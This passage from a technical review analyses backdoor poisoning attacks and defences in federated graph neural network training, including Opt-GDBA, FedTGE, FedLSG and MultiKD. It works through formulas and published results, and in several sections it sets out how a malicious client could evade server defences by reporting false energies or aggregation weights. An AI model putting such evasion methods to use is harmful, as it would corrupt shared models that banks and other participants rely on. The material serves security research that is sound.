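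Both *Bkd-FedGNN* and Wan and colleagues vary structure between clients by using the division by community described earlier. Wan and colleagues also skew labels and features, each with a parameter $\alpha$ of 0.5, but don't explain how. In federated learning, $\alpha$ usually controls a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. If it does here, and there are ten clients, a client's share of any class averages 10% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so many clients would have almost no examples of some classes.

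These methods create more than one kind of difference at once. For example, dividing a citation network by community also skews the clients' labels and features, because papers that cite each other are often about the same topic.

### Two opposite expectations

Differences could help the attacker because honest training may then do less to weaken the backdoor. If honest clients have similar graphs, their updates tend to weaken it in the same way. If their graphs differ, some clients may have nothing that resembles a triggered graph, and their training may leave the backdoor alone. In the simplified model used earlier, let $s$ be the attackers' combined weight and $r$ the fraction of the backdoor that honest training removes per round. The backdoor then settles at a strength of

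$$b = \frac{s}{1-(1-s)(1-r)}$$

With a malicious weight of 20%, the backdoor's strength is 0.33 if every honest client removes half of the backdoor per round. If only half of the honest clients do so and the rest leave it unchanged, $r$ is 0.25 and the strength rises to 0.50. Differences between clients' graphs may also hide a malicious update from a server that looks for outliers, but the results below all come from plain averaging, so this can't explain them.

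Clients with different data update the model in different ways, so the attacker has to train its backdoor into a model that keeps changing. An honest client with no graphs of the target class can also weaken the backdoor, because it can lower its loss by making that class less likely for every graph, including triggered ones. An honest client with only target-class graphs makes that class more likely, which helps the attacker. Which labels the honest clients hold may therefore matter as much as how strongly they differ.

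### Opt-GDBA with single-label clients

The table shows Opt-GDBA's success rates in percent, first for triggers whose size the attack chooses and then for four-node triggers. A fifth of the clients were malicious.

| Dataset | Evenly divided | One class per client | Uneven class shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN | 99 / 99 | 98 / 96 | 94 / 97 |
| MUTAG | 95 / 85 | 95 / 94 | 93 / 90 |
| PROTEINS | 90 / 90 | 94 / 93 | 90 / 89 |
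| DD | 86 / 78 | 87 / 75 | 82 / 74 |
| COLLAB | 86 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 83 / 82 |
| RDT-M5K | 90 / 89 | 89 / 88 | 90 / 90 |

When each client held only one class, the attack's average success rate stayed within one percentage point of the evenly divided case. When class shares were uneven, it fell by about two points for the first kind of trigger and less than one for the second. The largest single change was a nine-point gain on MUTAG.

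In the single-label test on BITCOIN, the target is the label for lawful transactions. Half of the graphs have this label, so about 20 of the 40 clients must hold only lawful graphs. A malicious client among them can insert triggers but has no labels to change, so it can only carry out a clean-label attack, which is normally much weaker. If the researchers chose the eight malicious clients at random, about four would be in this position. The chance that all eight would be is only about 1 in 600, but for a lone attacker it would be 1 in 2.

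Malicious clients with only unlawful graphs, in contrast, have an unusually easy task. They insert triggers into half of their graphs and relabel those as lawful. The trigger is then the only systematic difference between the two classes in their data, so their models are likely to learn it. The average number of relabelled graphs also stays the same, because a client with an even mix relabels about a quarter of its graphs, while a single-label client relabels half if they are unlawful and none if they are lawful. These effects could cancel out and leave the success rate about the same.

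The test with uneven class shares is more informative because every malicious client can relabel something. But a client with 90% unlawful graphs would relabel about 45% of its data and one with 10% would relabel about 5%, which again averages 25%. Neither test covers the case where the malicious clients together have few graphs to relabel.

Clean accuracy is also surprisingly stable. With one class per client it stayed within one point of its value on evenly divided data, although such a client can classify all its own graphs correctly by always giving the same answer. One possible explanation is that clients trained only briefly in each round. Suppose $K$ clients with equal amounts of data each take a single gradient step of size $\eta$ from the shared parameters $w$. The average of their models is

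$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(w - \eta \nabla L_k(w)\big) = w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

where $L_k$ is client $k$'s loss and $L$ is the average loss over all clients. This is exactly the step that training on the pooled data would take, so the division of the graphs makes no difference. With many local steps, the clients' models drift apart and the equality fails. If local training was short, the single-label test may hardly have changed what the honest clients contributed.

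*Bkd-FedGNN* found that differences between clients' data had no consistent effect on backdoors in whole-graph classification. Attacks on GCN were more successful when clients had similar data, but attacks on GAT and GraphSAGE were more successful when the data differed. By default only one of the five clients was malicious, so the results may depend heavily on which graphs that client received. If it held 60% of the data and the server weighted clients by the amount of data they held, it would have three times the influence it would have with an equal share.

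### Attacks on nodes

Most of the evidence on node classification suggests that attacks work better when the graph is divided among clients at random than when it is divided by community. Both *Bkd-FedGNN* and the tests by Wan and colleagues found this. The table gives Wan and colleagues' attack success rates (%) for those two divisions and for skewed labels and features, using plain averaging with 30% of clients malicious.

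| Network | Random division | By community | Skewed labels | Skewed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81 | 75 | 26 | 55 |
| PubMed | 96 | 94 | 89 | 68 |
| Co-authors (CS) | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Co-authors (Physics) | 84 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Photo | 95 | 33 | 46 | 42 |
| Mean | 87 | 65 | 52 | 51 |

Every kind of difference lowered the success rate on every network. Dividing by community also lowered the mean rate at other shares of malicious clients, from 79% to 57% with 10% of clients malicious and from 86% to 68% with 50%. The only exception among the 15 comparisons was Cora with 10% of clients malicious. A shortage of suitable labels can't explain these drops, because the attackers put their triggers on unlabelled nodes and could give them any label.

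However, a random division also loses more edges, which makes a trigger stronger at the node it touches, as in the earlier example with accounts A to F. The size of this effect depends on the network. With ten clients, a random division would leave a node on Photo with about 3.4 neighbours instead of 34, and one trigger node would supply 19% of its first-layer average. If a community division kept all the node's neighbours, the trigger would supply only 3%. On Cora, the same calculation gives 42% and 17%, a much smaller relative change.

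The measured drops fit this explanation. Dividing by community weakened the attack by only two points on PubMed and six on Cora, which are both sparse, but by around 20 on the denser co-author networks and 62 on Photo, the densest. Part of the effect could therefore come from the trigger having more competition from neighbours, rather than from disagreement between clients. Skewing the labels may cause the same problem to a lesser degree, since neighbours tend to share labels and grouping by label would preserve more edges. To separate the effects of competition and disagreement, researchers could divide the network by community and then delete edges at random until each client has as few as it would under a random division.

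The drop for Photo may also be overstated. With a random division, the attack's success rate was 95% at a malicious share of 30%, but only 82% at 10% and 80% at 50%. Clean accuracy was also lower in the 30% run, at 82% compared with 91% in the other two. If the starting point were closer to 80%, the drop would be a little under 50 points.

PubMed stands out because community division and skewed labels hardly protected it. *FedLSG* attributes this to the strong tendency of same-class nodes in PubMed to be connected, which makes it easier for injected patterns to align with the target class.

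### After the attackers stop poisoning

A malicious client might take part only briefly, or an investigator might expel it. Durability is how long the backdoor keeps working after the client is gone. In the simplified model, a backdoor with initial strength $b_0$ has strength $b_0(1-r)^t$ after $t$ clean rounds. If honest training removed half of the remaining strength each round ($r = 0.5$), less than 0.1% of the original would remain after ten rounds.

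The experiments with Opt-GDBA show a much smaller decline. Yang and colleagues continued training for another 200 rounds using only clean graphs, then measured the success rate again. The table gives the average drop in success rate across the six datasets, in percentage points.

| Trigger size | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 nodes | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
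| 5 nodes | 4.7 | 7.0 | 26.5 |

The success rate of triggers with three or four nodes never fell by more than eight percentage points on any dataset. With four-node triggers and 20% of clients malicious, it fell from 99% to 95% on BITCOIN. The success rate doesn't directly measure the backdoor's strength, since a much weaker backdoor may still be enough to change the predicted label. If the two were proportional, honest training would be removing only about 0.02% of the backdoor per round.

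These 200 rounds may also be a weak test of how long a backdoor lasts. A model that already fits its training graphs gets only small gradients from them, so further training on the same graphs changes it very little. A bank's data changes as its customers and their payment habits change, and training on new data could weaken a backdoor more.

The exception is odd because it involves the largest trigger and the most attackers, which otherwise make a strong attack. Five-node triggers with a 30% share of attackers succeeded 91% to 96% of the time before the clean rounds and 60% to 77% afterwards. The drop was large on all six datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

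Clean training may have removed most of the planted backdoor but left weaknesses that a trained generator can exploit without poisoning. The remaining success rates are similar to the 67% to 78% that Opt-GDBA reached with a single malicious client among 40, when there was little poisoning. If so, smaller triggers seem durable partly because they depended less on poisoning. Measuring the same generator's success on an unpoisoned model, before and after the extra rounds, would test this.

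### Why honest training may not erase a backdoor

For models that don't use graphs, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Neurotoxin* that honest clients overwrite a backdoor when their updates change the parameters it relies on. The Neurotoxin attack therefore puts the backdoor mainly in parameters that honest clients hardly change. As an invented example, suppose that honest training removes 10% of a backdoor's remaining effect per round if it relies on parameters that honest clients change a lot, and 0.1% if it relies on parameters they hardly change. After 50 rounds, 0.5% of the effect is left in the first case and 95% in the second.

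Under this explanation, differences between clients' graphs could make a backdoor fade sooner or last longer. Clients with varied graphs probably change more of the model's parameters between them, which leaves the attacker fewer parameters that other clients rarely change. But each parameter may then matter to only a few clients, so the average update would change it more slowly.

*Neurotoxin*'s backdoor isn't permanent either. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, using FLAME as the defence and data that differed between clients. The malicious clients left after 400 rounds, and the honest clients continued training alone. *Neurotoxin*'s success gradually declined, while that of EDBA, a newer attack, stayed high. EDBA keeps optimising its trigger and is designed to separate the backdoor from the model's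 ordinary task.

Graph triggers may behave similarly. Honest clients keep training on small random patterns with the correct labels because their graphs contain them. Their graphs rarely contain a distinctive learned trigger, so their training is less likely to change the model's response to it.

### A backdoor as proof of ownership

The best evidence for this comes from *FedGMark* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which clients deliberately plant a backdoor as a watermark so that they can later prove that a stolen model is theirs. To prove ownership, they would show that they can predict how the model classifies specially marked graphs. A thief would want to remove the watermark without damaging the model.

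By default, 10 of 40 clients marked a tenth of their graphs, choosing only graphs that did not already have the target label. Each mark covered four randomly chosen nodes, and a generator learned which edges to place among them. With GIN as the model, the attack's average success rate over four datasets was 79% with learned edges, 69% with learned features, and 80% with both. This shows that edges alone can affect the success rate, which was unclear from the experiments with Opt-GDBA.

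In one test, a thief fine-tuned the finished model on some labelled data. Averaged over four datasets and three architectures, the success rate of random marks fell from 48% to 29%, while that of learned marks fell only from 76% to 73%. On PROTEINS with GIN, random marks fell from 56% to 27% and learned marks from 86% to 84%.

FedGMark also replaces the ordinary model with four smaller ones that vote, which may account for some of its resistance to fine-tuning. The voting made almost no difference to the mark's success rate when nobody tried to remove it, but Yang and colleagues don't report fine-tuning results for learned marks in a single ordinary model.

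Removal works much better if the thief has examples of marked graphs. In another test, the thief trained an unmarked model of the same design and copied into the stolen model the layers that most weakened the mark. With random marks, replacing one layer cut GIN's average success rate from 50% to about 20%. FedGMark withstood the replacement of two layers, but replacing five cut its success rate to 26% and changed clean accuracy by less than four points. Honest clients in a federation would not normally have examples of marked graphs.

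Ordinary differences between clients hardly affected the mark. Its average success rate was 78% when each client had only one class and 79% when graphs were divided evenly. Clients that gave their marked graphs a conflicting label lowered the rate far more, to 63% when 40% of clients did so. However, the one-class test has the same problem as it did for Opt-GDBA, which is that a client whose graphs all have the target label has nothing to mark.

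Fine-tuning a stolen, finished model is also a poor approximation of federated training that continues after the attackers leave. The thief trains alone on one dataset, while a federation averages updates from many clients whose data may conflict.

### Testing both at once

Neither study of learned graph patterns tests how long a pattern lasts when clients' graphs differ. Opt-GDBA ran its 200 clean rounds on evenly divided graphs, and FedGMark tested fine-tuning and single-label clients separately. *Bkd-FedGNN* varies when the attack starts but not when it ends, and Wan and colleagues don't measure what happens after the attackers leave. The CIFAR-10 experiment tests durability on non-identical data after the attackers leave, but with only one division of the data, so it can't show whether greater differences between clients would have made the backdoor last longer.

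An experiment on graphs could give the malicious clients the same data in every run, with the same number of relabelled graphs, and vary only how the remaining graphs are divided among honest clients. It would need to test several levels of difference in each of labels, features and structure, and keep the number of edges constant in tests on nodes. After 200 rounds, the malicious clients would be replaced by honest ones with the same graphs, but without the triggers and false labels. Removing the malicious clients without replacing them would also remove their graphs from the training data.

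The researchers would then continue training for several hundred rounds and regularly measure the attack at honest clients, using only graphs or nodes that don't already have the target label. They would need to test a fixed random trigger as well as a learned one, and freeze the generator when the attackers leave so that it can't adapt to later models. They would also need a control federation that nobody had poisoned. If $a_t$ is the success rate in the poisoned federation $t$ rounds after the attackers leave, and $c_t$ is the rate for the same triggers in the control, the surviving share of the backdoor is

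$$\frac{a_t - c_t}{a_0 - c_0}$$

If this share falls more slowly when honest clients differ more, their differences protect the backdoor, and if it falls faster, they help erase it. The effect may depend on whether the clients differ in labels, features or structure.

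## Can a server tell a malicious client from one whose graphs are merely unusual?

In experiments on node classifiers, a server that scores its clients can weaken a backdoor even when honest clients' graphs differ. When labels were unevenly distributed across clients, a defence called FedTGE cut the average attack success rate from 52% to 22%, while FLAME and FLTrust made almost no difference. It is much less clear how often the server penalises honest clients, because neither the FedTGE paper nor the paper on the newer FedLSG gives a false alarm rate. Both defences also rely on figures that clients calculate themselves, and their developers did not test them against clients that report false figures.

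### Honest outliers

Suppose one bank mostly serves trading companies, whose money often circles back to its source for lawful reasons. This bank's update will differ from those of banks that serve households. A malicious bank that attaches triggers to accounts and labels them lawful also sends an unusual update. The server lets in the backdoor if it keeps both banks, but if it excludes both, the global model may learn to flag honest trading companies.

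In *FedSDR*, Liu, Tan and colleagues describe a third case, in which errors in collecting or storing data have damaged an honest client's graph. Excluding that client might improve the global model, but accusing it of an attack would be wrong.

A lone attacker is especially hard to detect. In one test with three compromised clients, *FedGraph* (2026), a defence for federated training of language models, caught 77% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of the honest clients. With one compromised client, it caught it 30% of the time and wrongly flagged 11% of the honest ones. These percentages are consistent with a federation of ten clients, in which the server would flag an average of 0.3 malicious clients and one honest client, so more than three quarters of the flagged clients would be honest. The lone attacker also did little harm, with a success rate of 13% under plain averaging, compared with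 73% for three attackers.

Attackers can also try to look ordinary. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which covers federated learning in general, outlier detection works best against updates that differ most from honest ones. Attackers who adapted their updates to those of honest clients broke existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with only one. FedShift, the attack in *Hide and Find*, has a similar aim.

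### Scoring nodes by energy

FedTGE, the defence that Wan and colleagues propose, tries to measure how well each client's model fits that client's own graph. It uses a quantity called energy, which is low for nodes that look typical to the model and high for nodes that don't. If $f(v)[y]$ is the model's raw score for node $v$ and class $y$, the energy is

$$E(v) = -\log \sum_y e^{f(v)[y]}$$

The table shows three invented accounts.

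| Account | Score for "lawful" | Score for "laundering" | Probability of "lawful" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 98% | −4.02 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 73% | −1.31 |
| R | 1 | −3 | 98% | −1.02 |

P and R have the same probabilities, but their energies differ by 3 because P's scores are higher overall. Ordinary training only affects the differences between scores, so it gives the overall level no particular meaning.

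FedTGE therefore adds a second training step. Each client makes altered copies of its nodes by adding or removing edges and changing the features of each node and its neighbours. It then trains its model to give real nodes low energy and altered copies high energy. This takes ten passes by default and adjusts only the model's batch normalisation parameters, which rescale values between layers. The published loss formula is hard to reconcile with this goal, because it is a sum of squares that is smallest when a node and its altered copy have the same energy, so the code presumably does something else.

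The extra step could protect an honest client with unusual graphs. The bank with the trading companies trains its model to give those companies low energy, so its energies may look normal even if its update does not. A malicious client's triggers resemble the altered copies, which should raise the triggers' energy. But the client also trains its model to treat the triggered nodes as real, which lowers their energy, and it isn't obvious which effect should be stronger.

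### From energies to client weights

Each client uploads the energies of all its nodes. The server groups the clients with FINCH, a clustering method that needs no preset number of groups, and excludes the group with the higher average energy.

It then builds a graph of the remaining clients, in which it links two clients if the cosine similarity of their energies is at least 0.8. If client $k$ has $d_k$ links, its weight in the average is proportional to

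$$\beta_k\, e^{-E_k^*}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{d_k}{\sum_l d_l}$$

where $E_k^*$ is the client's energy after blending with those of the clients it is linked to. Low energy and many links both increase a client's weight. For example, suppose client A has links to B, C and D, and there is one more link between B and C. If their blended energies are equal, A has a weight of 37.5%, B and C have 25% each, and D has 12.5%. If D is an honest client with unusual graphs, it keeps some influence, but only a third as much as A.

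The threshold of 0.8 may be too easy to reach. Energies usually have the same sign, which makes their cosine similarity high. Two clients with energies of (−5, −3) and (−3, −5) have opposite patterns but a similarity of 0.88.

### How well FedTGE works

Wan and colleagues tested FedTGE on the same five networks as the conventional rules. The table gives the mean attack success rate in percent for four-node random triggers.

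| Division of the nodes | Malicious share | Plain averaging | FLAME | FedTGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 79 | 50 | 35 |
| Random | 30% | 87 | 47 | 29 |
| Random | 50% | 86 | 52 | 27 |
| By community | 10% | 57 | 29 | 21 |
| By community | 30% | 65 | 36 | 30 |
| By community | 50% | 68 | 36 | 25 |
| Skewed labels | 30% | 52 | 51 | 22 |
| Skewed features | 30% | 51 | 33 | 16 |

FedTGE has the lowest mean in every row. When 30% of clients were malicious, its average clean accuracy was the same as plain averaging's under a random division (84%) and four points higher under a division by community. It also cut the average success rate of GTA's generated triggers from 66% to 22%.

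The row for skewed labels is the best evidence that FedTGE can separate malicious clients from unusual ones, since FLAME failed there. However, average accuracy can stay high even when the server excludes an honest client. If the server dropped one bank with a rare kind of customer, accuracy for that bank's customers could fall sharply, while accuracy over all accounts might hardly change. Wan and colleagues could have checked for this by counting how often the server excluded each honest client.

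Results also varied widely between networks. When the division was random and 10% of clients were malicious, the attack succeeded on 2% of triggered nodes in Photo but 60% in the computer science co-author network, about the same as with FLAME.

In an ablation on two networks divided by community, most of the drop in attack success came from excluding clients. On PubMed, energy training and clustering alone cut the attack success rate to 33%, and adding the similarity graph made no noticeable difference. The similarity graph alone left the rate at 81%. The rate also varied widely with the clustering method, from 40% for k-means to 75% for DBSCAN and 86% for a method based on optimal transport. Most clustering methods should find a clearly separate group, so the malicious clients' energies were probably not clearly separate from the rest.

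### Reruns by other researchers

FedTGE also worked well on node classifiers in tests by Zhu and colleagues. With a fifth of clients malicious, it cut the average success rate of three attacks across four networks from 87% to 15%. But on classifiers of whole graphs, Opt-GDBA still succeeded 40% of the time on average, and 73% of the time on DD. Zhu and colleagues say this is because FedTGE focuses on single nodes and their surroundings, and so misses differences between entire graphs.

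NI-GDBA involves no poisoning, so the server has no malicious client to detect. FedTGE reduced the attack's average success rate only from 87% to 80%.

The same test also gives an indication of FedTGE's false alarms. Every client was honest, yet clean accuracy on all four datasets was 2.3 to 6.5 points lower with FedTGE than with plain averaging. Either the server excluded useful clients or the extra training step damaged their models. The graphs were evenly divided among clients, so the loss could be larger when clients differ.

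FedTGE did worse in *FedLSG*'s experiments, where 60% of the clients were malicious. UGBA, an attack that makes triggers resemble the nodes they attach to, still succeeded against it 60% of the time on average over four networks.

Zhu and colleagues found that the FedTGE defence made each client's work take four to eight times as long as ordinary training, but added only about 0.02 to 0.03 seconds on the server.

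### What a lying client could do

The server can't check the energies it receives, because it has no access to the clients' nodes. A malicious client could train a second, clean model and report its energies while submitting the backdoored model. This would require little more than an extra training run.

A malicious client could also report much lower energies to gain influence. Suppose seven clients remain, all linked to one another, each with an average energy of −4. One multiplies its energies by ten and reports an average of −40. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the client keeps all its links. If blending gives half the weight to a client's own energy, its share of the average rises from 14% to 59%.

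The clustering step may be even easier to abuse. If a malicious client reports energies low enough to put it in a group of its own, the honest clients form the group with the higher average, and a server that followed the published rule literally would exclude them all. The server could avoid this by never excluding a majority and by limiting the energies it accepts, but a malicious client could still report a clean model's energies.

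A client could even lower its energies without misreporting them. If it adds 3 to the model's score for every class, each node's energy falls by 3 and no prediction changes. Account R in the table above would then have the same energy as P. The server wouldn't detect this by recalculating the energies from the submitted model.

Wan and colleagues tested none of these strategies. Their attackers poison their graphs but otherwise follow the procedure.

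### Describing graphs to a language model

FedLSG scores edges as well as clients. Each client gives every edge in its graph a rule-based risk score, which is a weighted sum of five warning signs. An edge looks riskier if the two nodes it connects have dissimilar features, belong to different communities, have few neighbours of the same class, have neighbours in many communities, or share few neighbours.

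The client then selects up to 256 of the riskiest edges and turns their statistics into short sentences, such as that the edge crosses a community boundary or that only 20% of nearby nodes share a class. Each prompt combines these sentences with a description of one neighbouring node. A language model scores each prompt for suspicion, and the client averages the scores for each edge. To save computation, the clients use a small "student" model trained to imitate the full language model, which the server holds.

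The two scores combine into a single risk, which reduces the weight $s_{uv}$ that the graph model gives to the edge during message passing:

$$r_{uv} = a_1 r_{uv}^{\text{rule}} + a_2 r_{uv}^{\text{LLM}}, \qquad \tilde{s}_{uv} = s_{uv}(1 - \kappa_e r_{uv})$$

The constant $\kappa_e$ controls the size of the reduction. Weakening an edge does less harm than deleting it if the suspicion is wrong. In the earlier example, the payment from the attacker's new account T1 to A would probably score high because the two accounts share no partners. But a real customer's first payment could look much the same.

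FedLSG scores clients in a similar way. The rules consider how far a client's parameters are from the global model, how risky its edges are and how uneven its labels are, all relative to the other clients. The language model reads a summary of every client and rates how trustworthy each one seems. If the combined trust is $\tau_i$, the client's weight before normalisation is

$$w_i = 1 - \kappa_a(1 - \tau_i)$$

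apart from a factor that depends on the round.

Comparing clients with one another should make the rules more tolerant when all the clients have unusual graphs, but it doesn't help a single honest client that differs from the rest. For example, a bank with very few confirmed launderers loses trust under the label rule if the other banks have many.

### FedLSG's results

The table gives attack success rates in percent for FedTGE and FedLSG, in that order. The results come from *FedLSG*'s main experiments, which used 20 clients and networks divided by community.

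| Dataset | SBA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 13 / 0 | 20 / 3 | 35 / 6 |
| Pubmed | 19 / 0 | 77 / 32 | 21 / 8 |
| Flickr | 0 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 28 / 5 |
| Ogb-arxiv | 0 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 46 / 30 |

FedLSG had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in every test, and its clean accuracy was never more than about one point below that of the undefended model. But some of the tests seem easy. SBA never worked on the two large networks, and three other defences also stopped UGBA completely on Flickr. On Ogb-arxiv, the robust learning rate defence reduced UGBA's success rate to 2%.

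Another table in the paper gives 42% for UGBA on Pubmed instead of 32%, and only 9% when the researchers divided the network at random. In this case, at least, differences between clients made FedLSG much less effective. The attack's success rate also rose when the researchers increased the number of clients from 20 to 100. *FedLSG* suggests that more varied honest updates make poisoned ones harder to distinguish.

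It is doubtful whether these results come from detecting malicious clients. The appendix sets the "aggregation-level trust influence" at 0.08. If this is $\kappa_a$, a client with no trust still keeps a weight of 0.92. With 12 malicious clients among 20, perfect detection would then reduce their combined share of the weight only from 60% to 58%.

In another test, FedLSG kept the attack success rate low even when all 50 clients were malicious. Reweighting clients can't explain this, because there was no honest client to favour. The protection probably came from the edge scores, which either the malicious clients applied to their own poisoned graphs during training or the model applied to the test graph. A real attacker could skip the scoring during training, though an honest bank could still use it at test time.

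### How much the language model adds

The language model works mostly from statistics that the rules have already calculated, so it has little new information. Its size also made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Against DPGBA on Pubmed, the attack success rate was 8.2% with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and 7.3% with one of 14 billion. On Ogb-arxiv, the rates were 33% and 30%. The larger model improved clean accuracy by 2.5 points on Pubmed and 1.6 points on Ogb-arxiv.

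An ablation provides some evidence that the language model helps. Removing it from the clients substantially increased the attack success rate, and removing it from the server also weakened the defence. The paper shows these results only in a chart and does not test removing the language model from both the clients and the server. Comparison with a small classifier trained on the same statistics would show whether the language model's reasoning contributes anything that ordinary curve fitting could not.

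The ablation also tests the method for choosing $a_1$ and $a_2$, the weights of the two scores. FedLSG calculates these from the scores themselves, using the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$M_p = \sigma\big(\tau_p(1-|\tau_1-\tau_2|)\big), \qquad a_p = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,M_p}{\sqrt{M_1^2+M_2^2}}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the rule score and $\tau_2$ the language model's score for an edge. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 1.04 and 0.96. For any two scores between 0 and 1, both weights stay between about 0.94 and 1.06, so they hardly adapt. The "fixed" version in the ablation sets both weights to 0.5, which roughly halves the total risk. Its worse performance could simply mean that the defence needs to be stronger.

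### The adaptive attack and the cost

*FedLSG* also tests attackers who know the entire defence and optimise UGBA's and DPGBA's triggers against it, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. This is a stronger test than FedTGE received, but the attackers change only their triggers, not the values they report to the server. According to the paper's pseudocode, each client calculates its own aggregation weight and uploads it. If the server accepted any weight, a client could send 1,000 while 19 others each sent 1, and its update would make up 98% of the weighted average.

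*FedLSG* analyses how the amount of computation grows with the size of the network, but gives no running times. If each of 20 clients assesses 256 edges per round, a run of 200 rounds involves about a million assessments, some with several prompts. The researchers used four high-end consumer graphics cards. A consortium of banks could afford that, though the cost would be harder to justify if simpler rules worked as well.

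### Other ways to judge a client

A client's history may be more informative than a single update. *BackFed* describes FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates don't match the predictions. It might not flag an honest bank with unusual customers, because the bank's updates should be unusual in a similar way every round. But a malicious client that used the same trigger throughout might also look consistent. *A semantic-aware GNN malicious node detection framework* (2026) uses a graph neural network to detect malicious participants in ordinary federated learning, and reports results about 3% better than leading alternatives.

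Shi, Wan and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning*, defend against attacks on trained models. Each client attacks its own model, and the server gives more weight to clients whose models lose the least accuracy. If the clients report these results, a malicious one can claim a small drop. *MultiKD* repairs the global model on the server without judging clients.

### What the server learns about private graphs

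The extra information these defences collect can reveal private data. FedTGE's server receives a client's model and a list of its nodes' energies. If the client is a bank, someone at the server who knew an account's features and payment partners could calculate the account's energy with that model and look for the same number in the list. A match would suggest that the account belongs to that bank. Rounding the energies or sending only a histogram would make this harder, but might make detection less accurate.

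FedLSG's client summaries include the average number of neighbours, graph density and label entropy. Dividing the average number of neighbours by the density gives the number of nodes minus one. If a bank's accounts have four payment partners on average and the density is 0.0002, the bank has 20,001 accounts. With two classes, a label entropy of 0.29 means that one class makes up about 5% of the accounts, which in this setting would be the share marked as launderers. A bank might not want its competitors to know that. *FedLSG* argues that the summaries avoid exposing raw graphs, but does not measure what they leak.

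Inspecting clients' updates also conflicts with techniques that hide individual updates. In secure aggregation, for example, one bank can add a large random number to its update while another subtracts the same number, so the server learns only the total and can't tell which client sent an unusual update. Zhu and colleagues argue that inspection by the server defeats the purpose of both secure aggregation and differential privacy, which adds random noise. The conflict with differential privacy is weaker, since a server can still compare noisy updates, though less reliably. Zhu and colleagues' defence, GBHinder, avoids the problem because it runs entirely on the clients.

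## Can a model that already carries a backdoor be used safely?

A bank can use a backdoored model fairly safely against small triggers if it splits each graph into many pieces, classifies every piece and takes a majority vote. Yang and colleagues proved how many changes to a graph such a vote can withstand, but the guarantee often covers few graphs. On BITCOIN it held for 44% or 58% of the test graphs at 13 changes, and a model that gave every graph the same label would score 50%. The bank can instead try to repair the model. The MultiKD repair method cut Opt-GDBA's success rate to below 7%, but its developers did not test it against an attack that searches the finished model for weaknesses.

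### Pruning and ordinary distillation

Pruning deletes part of a neural network, on the theory that a backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. If 10 of a layer's 50 neurons hardly react to clean graphs, deleting them should reduce accuracy only slightly and may remove the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues tried pruning models that Opt-GDBA had attacked, apparently with four malicious clients and a poisoning rate of 10%. Pruning 20% of the model sharply reduced its clean accuracy, so the deleted parts must have helped classify clean inputs. Perhaps this is to be expected with learned triggers, which probably activate many of the same neurons as real members of the target class.

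Another defense is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" on clean graphs. Since clean graphs never contain the trigger, the student should learn the ordinary task without the backdoor. In tests, however, distillation barely reduced the success rate of the Opt-GDBA attack. This may be because a student that closely imitates its teacher also shares any weaknesses that did not come from poisoning.

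The amount of clean data also matters. According to *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), which concerns ordinary graph models, fine-tuning in earlier studies needed clean data equal to 20% of the dataset to bring attack success below 25%, while distillation needed 15% of the dataset to do the same. The paper's own method, GraphNAD, needs less. It fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model, then uses that copy as a teacher and trains a student model to match its internal states as well as its outputs.

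### Distillation from several teachers

*MultiKD* adapts this idea to a federation. In every round, the server averages the clients' models as usual and uses the average as the student. The teachers are the models the selected clients just submitted, including any malicious ones. The server trains the student for ten passes over a small set of clean labelled graphs, then sends it to the clients as the new global model.

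It may seem odd to learn from a backdoored teacher. The argument in *MultiKD* is that such a teacher behaves normally on clean graphs, so its internal states there still reflect the real task. The student copies two properties of those states. The first is attention, which here means how strongly a layer responds to each node. If $H^{l(j)}$ holds the $j$-th number that layer $l$ computes for every node, the attention map is

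$$A(H^l) = \sum_j \big|H^{l(j)}\big|^2$$

The server then subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a layer outputs (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for three accounts. Their attention values are 5, 1 and 1, which become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 after normalisation. If another model's outputs are all twice as large, its attention values are 20, 4 and 4, but its normalised map $\hat{A}$ is the same, so only the accounts' relative importance matters.

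The second property is how similar the maps of different layers are. For every pair of layers, the server computes the cosine similarity of their maps and enters it in a matrix $R$. The similarity is 1 if the first account dominates in both layers, as in the example, and −0.5 if the first account dominates in one layer and the second account in the other.

The student's training loss combines both with ordinary training on the true labels:

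$$L = L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha \sum_l \lambda_l \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \big\lVert \hat{A}^l_{\text{student}} - \hat{A}^l_i \big\rVert^2 + \beta\, \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \big\lVert R_{\text{student}} - R_i \big\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of teachers, $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the labels, the $\lambda_l$ are weights for the layers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5.

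The server's clean graphs are 5% of the test set, or about 41 graphs on NCI1, 20 on AIDS, 12 on DD and 11 on PROTEINS. If the researchers then measured accuracy on the whole test set, the result would be slightly inflated. A model that was 70% accurate on new graphs but had memorised the server's 5% would score 71.5%.

### How well MultiKD works

The experiments used ten clients, five of which took part in each round. The paper does not state how many were malicious. The malicious clients poisoned half of their graphs, and by default a trigger had 30% as many nodes as an average graph. The table gives the mean attack success rate (%) over the four datasets, calculated from the published results. "Voting" is the certified defence described later in this section.

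| Attack | No defence | FLAME | FedTGE | Voting | MultiKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random triggers | 28 | 15 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
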